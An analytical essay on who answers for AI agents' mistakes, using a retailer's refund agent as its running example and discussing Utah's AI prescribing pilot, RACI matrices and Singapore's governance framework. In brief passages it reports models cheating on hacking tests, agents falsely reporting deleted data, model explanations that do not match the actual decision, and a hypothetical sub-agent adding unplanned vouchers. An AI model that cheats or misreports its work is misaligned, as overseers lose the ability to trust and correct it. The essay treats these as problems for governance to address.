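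Their better reply is that Utah is starting to build the institutions that agents lack. One option in the state's slides resembles a doctor's career, with training that the federal drug regulator evaluates, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and continuing enforcement by the licensing authority. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the state has already given something that isn't human a medical licence in all but name. He does not oppose this, but wants agents to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

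The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state kept the pilot going and set up a joint working group with the board. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October Utah had four such pilots and two health systems had signed on.

Doctronic's agent does not take on a doctor's duty to answer for its decisions as it gains authority. Utah has also promised not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely because his name is on the agent's prescription renewals, provided he has no direct contact with patients or their other clinicians. An injured patient can still sue Doctronic.

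### Agents that give and demand accounts

Cranefield and Oren want software agents to take part in accountability themselves. They propose a research programme in which agents would explain their conduct, demand explanations from other agents, and change their behavior as a result.

Suppose the retailer adds a second agent to track stock. Before the refund agent refunds the coffee machine, it has to anticipate what it might be asked later, so it saves the complaint, the tracking status and the policy line it relied on. A week later, the stock agent sees that no coffee machine has arrived and asks why the refund agent gave the customer her £240 back. The refund agent answers that the return was "registered", which it took to mean "confirmed". The stock agent checks this against the parcel company's documentation and rejects the explanation. It can then tell the refund agent to reclaim the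 money and to wait for a warehouse scan in future. It could also withdraw the refund agent's power to pay without approval.

Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to work harder at goals for which it may face a penalty, and other agents to learn when one explains its failure. The penalty works only on an agent that takes penalties into account. Kouremetis's hacking tests offer some support for this, since models on average cheated much less when their instructions spelled out the consequences, though a few cheated more.

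The refund agent's explanation may also be false. Agents have reported deleting data that was still there, and when a language model explains a decision, it generates new text that may not match how it reached that decision. People also give false or self-serving accounts, and institutions have found ways to deal with them. Cranefield and Oren trace two traditions of account-giving back to the ancient world. Elected officials in Athens had to justify their conduct to an assembly ten times a year, and their fate depended on how persuasive they were. The steward of an estate had to produce figures that an auditor could verify.

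An agent that can argue fluently for a wrong answer could persuade the Athenian assembly, so the steward's audit is the safer model. In the refund case, the explanation was useful mainly because the stock agent could tell from it where to look. The evidence against the explanation came from warehouse and parcel company records, which the refund agent had not written.

The agent asking the questions can make mistakes too. If both agents run on the same model, the stock agent may also read "registered" as "confirmed" and accept the explanation. Doctronic's proposal has a language model review every patient conversation, but it also lets pharmacists send any renewal back to a doctor. Outside checks like this matter more than the number of agents questioning each other.

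At its best, this process would find mistakes quickly and stop agents from repeating them. It would not compensate a customer who lost money, because neither agent has money to pay them.

### Money held against an agent's mistakes

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets aside the question of what a person really is. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate. A society could, for example, make an agent subject to penalties without letting it vote. The paper also suggests that courts could seize an agent's operating capital.

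Leibo and colleagues borrow the idea that an AI agent could answer for itself from maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts allow claimants to sue the ship itself, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. If the owner does not appear and pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no person left to sue, but a court could still take its money or "arrest" its software.

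For this to work reliably, money for damages has to be set aside before any harm occurs. An owner might register an agent and deposit a sum to cover any damages it causes, or buy insurance. A victim would claim against the registered agent, a court would decide the claim, and the agent would stop work until someone topped up the fund. Roman law had a similar arrangement for slaves, who could own nothing. A master could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*, and people with claims from those dealings could sue the master up to the fund's value.

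The fund may be too small to cover customers' losses. Suppose the retailer deposits £50,000 and its agent wrongly charges 400 customers £240 each. The fund could repay only about 52% of the £96,000 they lost. Insurance could cover more, but insurers prefer unrelated risks, and a fault in a popular model could produce claims against hundreds of retailers in the same week. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Mello told Marketplace that the courts have not yet worked out whether the company bears the responsibility that normally falls on the prescribing doctor.

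Even a generous fund would not deter the agent. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *AI & Global Governance* (2018) that legal deterrence depends on the suffering people feel when they lose liberty, property or status, and that nobody can yet build an AI system that such losses would deter the way they deter a human.

Supporters can reply that the threat of arresting a ship works by making its owner take more care. A retailer would likewise take more care if it stood to lose its deposit, or if its insurer raised the premium after every claim. This is a good reply when an agent has an owner, but the comparison with ships best fits an agent that has none. Seizing that agent's money would compensate victims and perhaps stop the agent, but there would be no owner to deter.

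### Coming back under a new name

An agent is harder to stop than a ship, which a court officer can chain to a dock, because anyone with a copy of the agent's software can start it again elsewhere. A surgeon who loses her licence would struggle to return as somebody else, because her face, qualifications and former colleagues all connect her to her past. People would have to deliberately make it this hard for an agent to return under a new identity.

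Leibo and colleagues want each agent to have a stable "address" through which others can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. A trusted authority could keep a register, or the agent could have a cryptographic identity proved with a secret key. The register would have force if banks and marketplaces refused to deal with unregistered agents. If an agent failed to pay what it owed, the authority would cancel its registration, and the agent could no longer trade.

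Whoever controlled the agent would then be tempted to register it again as new. In the example of the 400 customers, the agent still owes £46,000 after its fund has paid out. A second deposit of £50,000 would cost the controller little more than lost interest, so abandoning the old identity would be cheaper than paying the debt. The authority could prevent this by recording who controls each agent and refusing anyone with unpaid judgments. If an agent had no known controller, the authority would have to recognise the software, which might by then have a new model or slightly different instructions.

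### Whether an agent should be a legal person

Bryson opposes presenting AI systems as responsible or as legal entities. She defines trust as a relationship between peers. Only other software could be an AI system's peer, and software doesn't trust, so by her definition nobody can trust AI. She adds that nobody should need to, because engineers can find out how likely a system is to do its task, and good records of how people built, tested and used it let others hold those people to account.

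The argument from trust depends heavily on how she defines trust, since patients trust surgeons who are not their peers in surgery. Her confidence in records came partly from driverless cars. After each fatal crash, she wrote, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. The log of the coffee-machine refund does not contain that kind of explanation. She also observes that societies have held banks to account for centuries although nobody can see into a banker's brain. A bank is itself a legal person, as supporters of personhood might point out, but its managers and shareholders suffer when it pays a fine, and an agent has no such people inside it.

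Her warning that AI legal persons would be "the ultimate shell company" is harder to answer. A firm could register an agent as a separate legal person, give it a small fund, and keep the profits from its work. If the agent caused more damage than the fund could cover, the victims could not collect the rest, and the firm could start again with another agent.

Maritime law itself gives some reason to worry, because an American statute of 1851 lets a shipowner who did not know of the fault cap its liability at the ship's value after the accident. The owners of the *Titanic* invoked this law when little remained of the ship except its lifeboats.

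Legal personhood for agents could also obscure human responsibility, even if the law left firms fully liable. Thompson observed that when a leader "takes responsibility", the search for others who were responsible tends to end early. Blaming an agent could end the search in the same way, without anyone at the firm having to resign.

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as divisible, so its supporters can answer that a court should be able to seize an agent's fund without releasing anyone else from liability. Roman law made a similar distinction, since a master who had authorised a deal owed the full amount, however small the *peculium*. A legislature could also reserve personhood for agents whose owners nobody can find. These limits would remove most of the danger that Bryson describes, but they would also make personhood of little use in ordinary business. The refund agent, for example,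 belongs to a retailer with a bank account, so an overcharged customer can already sue the retailer.

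## The view that a responsibility matrix can place every agent under a named person

An overcharged customer can sue the retailer, but the lawsuit does not settle who inside the company is accountable for its refund agent. Managers had this problem with human employees long before AI, and many deal with it by listing every task in a table and naming one person accountable for each. Supporters of the third view think the same table will work for agents. They don't think it matters that an agent has nothing to lose, because the person named in the table has something to lose.

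### One accountable person for each task

An ordinary organisation chart shows who reports to whom. By the 1950s some companies were also drawing linear responsibility charts, which listed tasks along one side and roles along the other, with a symbol in each cell for the part that role played. The RACI matrix is the best-known version. It uses four letters:

- **R (Responsible)** marks whoever does the work.
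- **A (Accountable)** marks the person who answers for whether it is done properly, and who usually delegates it.
- **C (Consulted)** marks people whose opinion is sought, in a two-way conversation.
- **I (Informed)** marks people who only hear about progress or the result.

Several people can share an R, and one person can hold both the R and the A. In the strict version, though, each task has exactly one A. If two managers answered for refunds, each could assume the other had checked them, and each could blame the other after a mistake.

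Some guides define the letter A as the person who answers for the work, and others as the person who approves it. These are usually the same person. A senior engineer who signs every drawing her team produces does both. But nobody approves the retailer's refunds under £300, so the person with the A for those payments answers for work he has not seen. Some variants of the matrix add separate letters for a verifier and a signatory, which at least makes it obvious when a task has neither.

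A RACI matrix identifies what Bovens calls the actor but not the forum, the person who can question the accountable person and decide what should follow. This is a small problem inside a company, where the head of customer service already has a boss. The matrix also deals mainly with forward-looking responsibility, and does not settle whether the head of customer service is to blame for a wrong refund.

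### Tool, worker, or a letter for each kind of action

The simplest way to handle an agent in the matrix is to leave it out, as one would a spreadsheet. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a case in which PwC Singapore does something like this. PwC uses three agents to draft research sections for internal reports and divides the duties among people. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, engineers build and monitor the system, and users review each draft before anyone relies on it. This arrangement is sensible because a person checks all the output. At the retailer, no person handles the small refunds, so leaving the agent out would mean giving the R to somebody who had never seen them. A new finance director also could not tell from that matrix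 that an agent was deciding whom to pay.

Managers can instead treat the agent as a worker and give it an R under a person who holds the A, so that the matrix shows where the agent acts. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, by Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, similarly advises companies to treat agents as workers, and not simply as tools, to get their full benefit. The drawback is that the word "responsible" can suggest that an agent with an R shares the blame.

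*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses DACI, a variant of RACI whose letters stand for Driver, Approver, Contributor and Informed. In its example, a user tells an agent to phone somebody and the agent gets the command wrong. The agent is the Driver and is expected to take the largest share of responsibility. The user is the Approver and bears some of the consequences for not noticing the mistake in time. The company that made the agent is a Contributor and may be liable if the error came from an apparent flaw in its algorithms and did serious harm. This places most of the responsibility on the one party that cannot pay or be punished. An agent can safely have an R, for Responsible, only if everyone takes the letter to mean just that the agent does the work.

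A third approach sets the letters separately for each class of action. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that sells business automation, did this for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

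Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, propose a similar ladder for small and medium-sized companies, from no automation at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. At level 3, a person approves what the agent does. At level 4, the agent handles standard cases itself and hands off the rest. They recommend levels 2 to 4 and advise against starting with autonomous high-value payments. They also recommend a one-page charter for every agent that lists its purpose, permitted and forbidden actions, human owner and shutdown procedure. Their minimum controls include both a business owner and a technical owner. Having two owners breaks the rule of one A unless the company also specifies what each owner answers for.

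Assigning the matrix's letters by class of action suits the refund agent best, because a £15 refund for a broken mug and a £2,000 refund for a sofa need different treatment. This depends on sorting the cases correctly, which is easier with a limit in pounds than with a judgement about urgency and complexity. At Dayos, the agent itself judges how urgent and complex each request is, so if it mistook a risky request for a routine one, it could also bypass the engineer who should have approved it.

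None of these schemes comes with evidence that it prevents mistakes. IMDA reports that Dayos replaced its ticketing software in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no error rate from before or after the switch. Koch and Wellbrock call their framework conceptual and say it still needs validation.

### Two votes by an expert panel

Giving an agent an R might look like treating it as an autonomous decision maker. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked their expert panel whether responsible governance that treats agents this way "will fail". Of the 29 experts who responded, 72% agreed (including 17% who strongly agreed), 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026).

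The majority worried mostly about companies using the agent as an excuse. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore said that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to shed responsibility. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, pointed out that people build agents, companies deploy them and somebody profits from what they do.

Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed because such governance "does not necessarily fail". This is a modest claim, but the statement allowed no exceptions, so a single success would refute it. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management took a middle position. She would not treat agents as autonomous decision makers when the stakes are high, but thought it "may be just fine" in other contexts. These could include password resets, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. Her view fits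 well with setting the matrix's letters by class of action.

The vote is evidence against marking an agent as accountable (A) in the matrix, but not against marking it as responsible (R) under somebody else. The article on the panel recommends naming an accountable human for every decision. It also recommends governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that deploys the agent, so that responsibility is shared. SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, because naming a person is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility. A matrix can ease this tension inside one company by making different people accountable for different tasks.

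An earlier vote gives less support to relying on RACI. In 2025, 69% of the panel agreed that holding agents accountable requires new management approaches. BCG (2025) attributes this figure to executives, but it comes from the panel's experts. RACI dates from the 1950s, so it is hardly new, although a supporter could argue that adding agents to it is a new approach. Both votes record what a few dozen invited experts expect, and neither measured how companies with or without a matrix have fared. There may soon be more companies to study, as BCG also reports a survey in which 10% of companies let agents make decisions, a share expected to reach 35% within three years.

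### What Singapore asks of organisations

Singapore's framework is one of the most detailed official attempts to put people in charge of agents. IMDA launched it in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

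IMDA asks organisations to divide duties among four groups. Leaders set goals, permitted uses and limits on the data agents can access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and attack the system themselves to find weaknesses. Users follow the organisation's policies and report problems.

Every agent should also have its own identity in a central register, so that the organisation can tell which agent did what and remove those it no longer needs. Koch and Wellbrock cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish the activity of agents from that of people. In such an organisation, a manager might accept accountability for an agent's payments and then have no way to find out which payments it had made. IMDA adds that people should generally not be able to give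 an agent more authority than they have. If the support worker cannot issue a £500 refund, she should not be able to get the agent to issue it.

IMDA's framework does not require a named person for each agent, because an organisation can instead register an agent under a department or under another agent that supervises it. A department is a poor substitute for one accountable person because its members can blame one another. Registering an agent under a supervising agent leaves no one accountable unless a person answers for the supervising agent. PwC's use case owner is closer to what supporters of the matrix want, but IMDA presents it as an illustration.

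IMDA wants people to approve significant actions before they happen, including high-stakes decisions, unusual behavior and hard-to-reverse actions such as payments. Elsewhere, it describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The retailer's £300 limit follows the second passage. The coffee machine case supports the first, because the retailer now has to persuade a customer to return £240 that is already in her account.

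The framework is at its best on how approvers become less careful. They get tired of alerts and come to trust a system that has usually been right. IMDA therefore asks organisations to audit the reviewers as well as the agent. A reviewer who almost never rejects anything, or who spends only seconds on each case, may have stopped reading. IMDA also suggests that the system refuse an action by default when nobody is available to review it.

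### A matrix for the refund agent

The retailer could draw up the following matrix. The engineer works for the retailer and maintains the agent, and the risk officer reports to the finance director. An empty cell means the party is not involved in the task.

| Task | Agent | Head of customer service | Engineer | Risk officer | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | | C | A, R | C | C |
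| Setting the refund limit | | A, R | C | C | |
| Paying refunds under the limit | R | A | | I | |
| Approving refunds above the limit | C | A, R | | I | |
| Monitoring payments | | A, R | R | I | |
| Responding to incidents | | R | R | A | C |

The agent does the work in only one row of the matrix. For refunds above the limit, it is consulted, meaning it assembles the evidence and recommends a decision. For monitoring, the engineer keeps the logs and the head of customer service reads a sample of the refunds. After an incident, the engineer stops the agent and the head of customer service deals with the customers. The risk officer is accountable for the response, because otherwise the head of customer service would be leading an inquiry into his own decisions.

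He still has four of the six As. He sets the limit, answers for the payments made under it and checks whether they were right. The retailer could make the risk officer accountable for monitoring instead. She would have less reason to overlook a bad result, but she knows less about refunds.

The matrix would have made little difference to the finance director after the coffee-machine refund, because she went straight to the head of customer service anyway, but it might have helped earlier. A manager who has to put his name beside "paying refunds under the limit" has a reason to ask how the agent knows that goods have come back. He might then have insisted on a warehouse scan or set the limit at £50. The best argument for the matrix is that it gives somebody a personal reason to ask awkward questions while the answers can still change the system. It also costs almost nothing and needs no new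 law.

However, the mistake involves a task missing from the matrix. Nobody is accountable for making sure that the agent correctly interprets what the parcel-tracking tool returns. The retailer can add a seventh row for this task and make the engineer accountable for it. Many safety procedures grow this way, with a line added after each accident. Somebody with experience of such systems might have thought of the row in advance, but nothing in the matrix shows when a task is missing.

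### What two hours of checking finds

The row for monitoring is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the retailer has grown and its agent now pays 4,000 refunds a day, of which 20 (0.5%) are wrong. The head of customer service checks a random 1% of the payments, or 40 a day, which takes him two hours at three minutes each.

On average, his sample contains 1% of the day's 20 errors, or 0.2 of an error, so he should expect to see about one every five days. The agent will have made 100 errors in that time. The chance that he sees none on a given day is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%. Over five days it is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a week without a visible mistake would be ordinary. He needs about 600 checks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. They would take him 15 days, by which time the agent would have paid about 300 wrong refunds.

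Checking every refund is hardly practical. Four thousand refunds at three minutes each would take 200 hours, or the full working day of 25 people. They would find at most 20 errors a day, so each error found would take at least ten hours of work. Letting the errors go would be cheaper unless the average wrong refund costs the retailer more than ten hours' wages.

A supporter of the matrix can fairly reply that the sample is there to estimate the error rate, not to catch individual errors. A supermarket manager answers for her cashiers without watching every transaction. She needs to know roughly how often they go wrong, and a sample can tell her. But 40 checks a day give only a rough estimate. After 25 days, the head of customer service will have made 1,000 checks and should have found about five errors. The true error rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%, or between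 6 and 47 wrong refunds a day. If errors come in batches, as they tend to with copies of one model, the range is wider. A sample of this size would reveal a sudden large rise in errors within a week or two, but it would not show him a slow rise from 0.5% to 0.7%.

He can find more errors by choosing what to check. Suppose 5% of refunds, or 200 a day, rest on a "registered" status alone, and these contain ten errors a day, half of the total. If he makes his 40 checks among them, he should find two errors a day instead of one every five days. But he has to know where the errors are first, and he would be less likely to find the ones he had not thought of.

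These figures also hold only if he recognises every error he sees. A tired reviewer with three minutes could easily have passed the coffee-machine refund. If he misses half the errors, he will find one about every ten days.

The low error rate also weakens one of IMDA's tests for inattentive reviewers. A perfectly attentive reviewer would reject only one refund in 200, and in more than a third of weeks he would reject none. In those weeks, his figures would match those of a colleague who approves everything without reading. The risk officer would learn more by planting a few refunds that she knows to be wrong and counting how many he catches, as airports do when they test baggage screeners with images of weapons.

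A manager who owned five agents with this workload, rather than one, would spend ten hours a day on checks. IMDA describes one company, Stability Solutions, that runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all its functions. A company can quickly assign a named person to each of 26 agents, but finding people with the time to supervise them is much harder. Interviews with workers who have to defend an AI system's decisions suggest that some already answer for systems they can't control.

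### Companies and tasks outside the chart

The model provider's column differs from the others because the retailer cannot give the provider orders. The engineer's manager can discipline him for ignoring his duties in the matrix, but if the provider does not respond when consulted about an incident, the retailer can only rely on its contract or switch providers. The engineer is accountable for choosing the model, but not for how the provider trained it. The people who might know why the model confuses "registered" with "confirmed" are listed, if anywhere, in another company's matrix. The parcel-tracking company and the software firm that built the agent have no columns, and adding them would create the same difficulty.

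A contract can serve some of the purposes of a letter. IMDA advises organisations to set terms for security, performance and data protection in their contracts, and to ask suppliers what their agents can do and how they handle data. The retailer could also require notice before the provider changes the model. If a supplier leaves gaps, IMDA suggests building a system in-house, choosing another supplier or giving the agent less to do. The drug company MSD cautiously restricts agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own systems by default. A firm with 75,000 employees can probably also negotiate better terms than a small shop, which may have to accept whatever the provider offers.

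Agents can also create tasks that no row covers. Suppose the refund agent speeds up its work by starting three sub-agents, one of which writes to customers. That sub-agent finds that customers stop complaining when it offers them a £20 voucher, and begins offering vouchers routinely. The matrix has no row for vouchers because nobody at the retailer had planned to offer any. IMDA acknowledges that current systems for checking identity struggle when agents start sub-agents.

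A rule that whoever is accountable for an agent is also accountable for every agent it starts would put every agent under a named person, but it would also make people accountable for tasks they never accepted. The head of customer service agreed to answer for refunds, and under this rule he would also answer for vouchers and anything else the sub-agents did. His A in the matrix would no longer show that he had considered and accepted the task, which was the reason for asking him to put his name to it.

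Agents can also conflict when each does its own job properly. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. If different managers own them, both can truthfully report that their agent worked as intended, while the customer waits for a refund that one agent promised and the other blocked. A matrix row for conflicts between agents would help if someone anticipated the need for it and gave its owner authority over both managers.

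Supporters of the matrix can handle most of these cases by adding a rule that an agent may not do anything that has no row. The voucher would then be forbidden until somebody had accepted the A for it. IMDA similarly suggests refusing any new type of action that has no approval policy. Such a rule would keep the chart complete, but an agent could still offer a voucher that the chart forbids. The retailer would need software that blocks the offer, and IMDA prefers such controls to instructions that an agent might not follow.

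## The view that people must fix accountability at the system boundary before deployment

Software can block an unwanted voucher only if someone has already decided what the agent may offer. On the fourth view, people should be accountable for that decision about what may cross the system boundary.

### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI agent cannot answer for what it does.
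2. People cannot review each of its actions at the speed at which it works.
3. People do decide what the agent can reach and what it can do there.
4. So people should answer for those decisions, and should do so when they make them.

Few people dispute that today's agents cannot be held accountable for their actions. As Bryson argued, even if a fund compensated the people they harmed, losing the money would not deter them.

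Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring may not work on software that acts at superhuman speed and scale. In *Own the Outer Loop*, Osmani (2026) describes the same problem in software engineering, where agents can produce more code than people can review. A retailer that uses an agent to handle refunds could still hire enough people to check every one, but it would then have little reason to use the agent.

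Reviewing results in bulk has a different weakness: it can come too late to prevent harm. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles email for the head of a research group. It declines meetings, each time for a good reason, such as a slot that is already full. By the end of the week, most of the people it has turned away are students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. A reviewer who read any one refusal would not object, and by the time the pattern is visible, the students have missed their meetings.

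People decide what an agent can do. Some agents pause for approval before every action, while others run whole workflows unsupervised. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* calls this difference a design choice and adds that it matters whether the developer, the deployer or the user makes it.

These premises don't fully support the conclusion, because someone can choose a limit carefully and still be unable to foresee a particular harm. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that a person is answerable for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues, following earlier work by Kiener, reply that this opportunity can come well before the act. The head of customer service had no chance to stop the coffee-machine refund, but months earlier he could have taken precautions against wrong refunds in general.

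On this account he owes the finance director an explanation even if he did nothing wrong. He can justify the limit, or admit that it was a mistake and offer an excuse, and she should consider blaming him only if he can do neither. This is a persuasive case for requiring explanations, which are a fairly small burden on an innocent person, but it does not show that she may penalise him when he is not at fault. Baum and colleagues also confine their account to one person who supervises one or more agents. They say it needs further work before it covers institutional principals, which include most companies that deploy agents.

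### From a standard of conduct to a specification

The provider or principal of an AI agent has to write down the standard of conduct before deployment, including details such as that printing a return label does not mean the customer has returned the item. Cheong and colleagues therefore describe the standard of conduct as turning into a design specification. Nobody has to write down such details for a human clerk, because if she pays a wrong refund, her manager can ask whether a sensible clerk would have paid it.

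This changes whom the finance director should question. Baum and colleagues would call the retailer's failure to define "confirmed" a specification failure and expect whoever set the rules to answer for it. If the rules had required a warehouse scan before payment and the agent had paid without one, they would call it a compliance failure and expect the system's provider to answer for it.

Some legal duties translate quite well into specifications. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a person's behalf, defines five of them in terms of events that can be checked in a log. An agent is obedient if it takes binding steps only within its authority and asks before going further. It is loyal if it never accepts terms worse than the person's current limit. This definition of loyalty is easy to check but lenient, because an agent that always settled a penny inside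 the limit would pass. The test separately reports how much better than the limit each deal was.

Some duties are hard to check with fixed programs. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* puts an agent's duties and permissions, including monetary limits and approved vendors, into a contract and checks the agent's behavior in 47 scenarios. Seven fixed programs handle clear-cut questions, such as whether the agent gave the user a chance to confirm. A language model judges whether the whole response was what a loyal agent would have done.

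A specification can also protect the retailer but not its customers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that agency law covers third parties as well as the agent and the principal, and the customers are third parties here. A payment limit would not protect them from an agent that refused every refund, because that agent would never exceed the limit.

### Where the argument comes from

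Writing about computing and accountability in 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described other barriers besides many hands. She thought that people blamed the computer, that firms owned software without accepting liability for it, and that engineers treated bugs as inevitable, so nobody had to explain them. Part of her remedy was a standard of care for software development, which would let outsiders distinguish an unlucky engineer from a careless one. The design-time argument applies the same idea to the people who set an agent's limits.

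The philosophical version of this view came from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners wanted "meaningful human control" but did not agree on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control. They framed these as design requirements because moral constraints can still make a difference while engineers are designing a system.

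Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts those reasons depend on, so that its behavior would differ if either did. They illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. The refund agent made a similar mistake by responding to a status message that often accompanies a return, when the retailer cared whether the coffee machine had been returned.

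The tracing condition requires at least one person, somewhere in the system's design or use, who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may fairly hold her to account for its effects. A pilot, for example, should check before take-off that the cockpit systems will let him do his duty, and the designers should not make that check unduly hard. Neither this condition nor the tracking condition requires a person to approve each act just before it happens, so the idea of meaningful human control suits agents. Such control does not guarantee good results, though, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people can have it over a system that pursues bad goals.

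Engineers reached a similar position through accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that in the machines preceding the Therac-25, the computer merely added convenience to hardware that could stand alone and had its own safety features. In the Therac-25, software checks replaced many of the electromechanical interlocks, according to btw.media. Investigators later found one of the same software errors in the older Therac-20, where it had blown fuses but hurt nobody because independent circuits stopped the beam. Nancy Leveson later argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents happen when a whole system, including its managers and regulators, fails to enforce its safety constraints, so even a part that works exactly as its makers intended can contribute to one.

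*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (OpenAI, 2023) brought several of these ideas together for language-model agents. It recommended restricting what agents can do, requiring approval for some actions and keeping the ability to shut an agent down. Agents were weak then, so the paper is now mainly of historical interest, but later frameworks repeat many of its recommendations.

### Drawing the boundary

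To apply the argument, the retailer first lists every action its agent can take that has an effect outside the system. Payments and emails are obvious examples. The list also includes queries to the parcel company, since they disclose which customer is returning what, and refusals, which are easy to forget because no money moves.

It then sorts the list by how much harm each action could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Reversibility matters because it determines how much staff can still fix when they discover a mistake late. They can reopen a wrongly closed complaint in seconds. The retailer can legally reverse a mistaken payment, but it has to persuade the customer to cooperate. Nobody can take back an email that discloses another customer's address.

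Delay can make an action easier to reverse. If the payment system held each day's refunds until evening, staff could compare them with the warehouse's scans and cancel the bad ones before any money left. Customers are used to waiting a few days for refunds, so the delay would cause little inconvenience.

Requiring a person to approve each step would be a poor rule for an agent that has to shut out an intruder. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) therefore considers time pressure alongside consequence, reversibility, whether anyone can verify the result, and whether attackers are likely to interfere. He also wants a framework to identify where agents may work alone. In the final of a 2025 competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems without human help found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software. Nobody needed to approve each step of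 that search, because the organisers knew where the flaws were and a bad patch in a competition harms no one.

The retailer should enforce its limits outside the model. An instruction such as "never refund more than £300" is more text for the model to interpret. If a separate program holds the bank credentials, the agent can only send it a request. The program pays only if the amount is within the limit, however persuasive the customer's email was.

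A second language model is a weaker check, because it may share the first one's blind spots. Ghanem measures this overlap with a ratio, ρ. The numerator is the share of cases in which the first model errs and the checker misses the error. The denominator is the share expected if the two models failed independently, which is the first model's error rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate on separately planted errors. A ratio of 1 means that the two fail independently.

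Suppose the refund agent gets 0.5% of refunds wrong and the checker misses 10% of planted errors. If they failed independently, 0.05% of refunds, or two of the 4,000 made each day, would be wrong and get through. But if both models tend to read "registered" as "confirmed", the checker might miss 60% of the agent's own errors. Then 0.3% would get through, or 12 a day, and ρ would be 6. Buying the checker from another company might not help much, since developers train their models on overlapping text. A program that looks for a warehouse scan would avoid this shared error because it doesn't interpret the status message.

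The retailer also has to define a safe stopping state. The EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state". The idea is useful even where the law does not apply. If an engineer cuts off the refund agent after it has paid a customer but before it has marked the order as refunded, it may pay her again when it restarts. A safer stop lets the agent finish that record, blocks new payments and passes open complaints to staff.

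For each limit, someone then records who approved it, when and why. Cheong and colleagues find that today's logs mostly serve debugging and are far from adequate for legal accountability. They want records of who shaped an agent's behavior at each stage, including cases where a provider's rules overrode a user's instructions. Bryson would go further and hold organisations liable unless they can prove that they took due care. Baum and colleagues warn that such paperwork can end up being done for show. The recorded reasons should therefore include figures that someone can check months later, such as "one in 20 refunds without a scan was wrong in March".

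Finally, the retailer lists the changes that require a review, such as a new model, a new status code from the parcel company, or an error rate above the recorded figure. It should also set a date for a review, because customers' habits can change while the system stays the same.

### Limits for the refund agent

The retailer can choose a limit for single payments by comparing the cost of a review with the money it saves. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one refund, *e* the share of refunds that are wrong, *k* the share of wrong refunds a reviewer catches, and *u* the share of the money the retailer would never recover. A review saves more than it costs when the refund is larger than *c* / (*e* × *k* × *u*).

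A three-minute review at £15 an hour costs £0.75. Suppose reviewers catch half the errors and the retailer never recovers the money. With 20 errors in 4,000 refunds, *e* is 0.005, and the threshold is 0.75 / (0.005 × 0.5 × 1) = £300, which is the retailer's existing limit.

It is also the wrong limit for almost every refund, because it is based on an average across two groups with very different error rates. The 200 refunds a day based only on a "registered" status contain ten errors, so their error rate is 5% and their threshold is only £30. The other 3,800 contain the remaining ten errors, so their error rate is about 0.26% and their threshold is about £570. The most useful boundary depends first on whether the warehouse has scanned the goods, and then on the amount. If customers paid back half of the money refunded by mistake, *u* would be 0.5 and every threshold would double.

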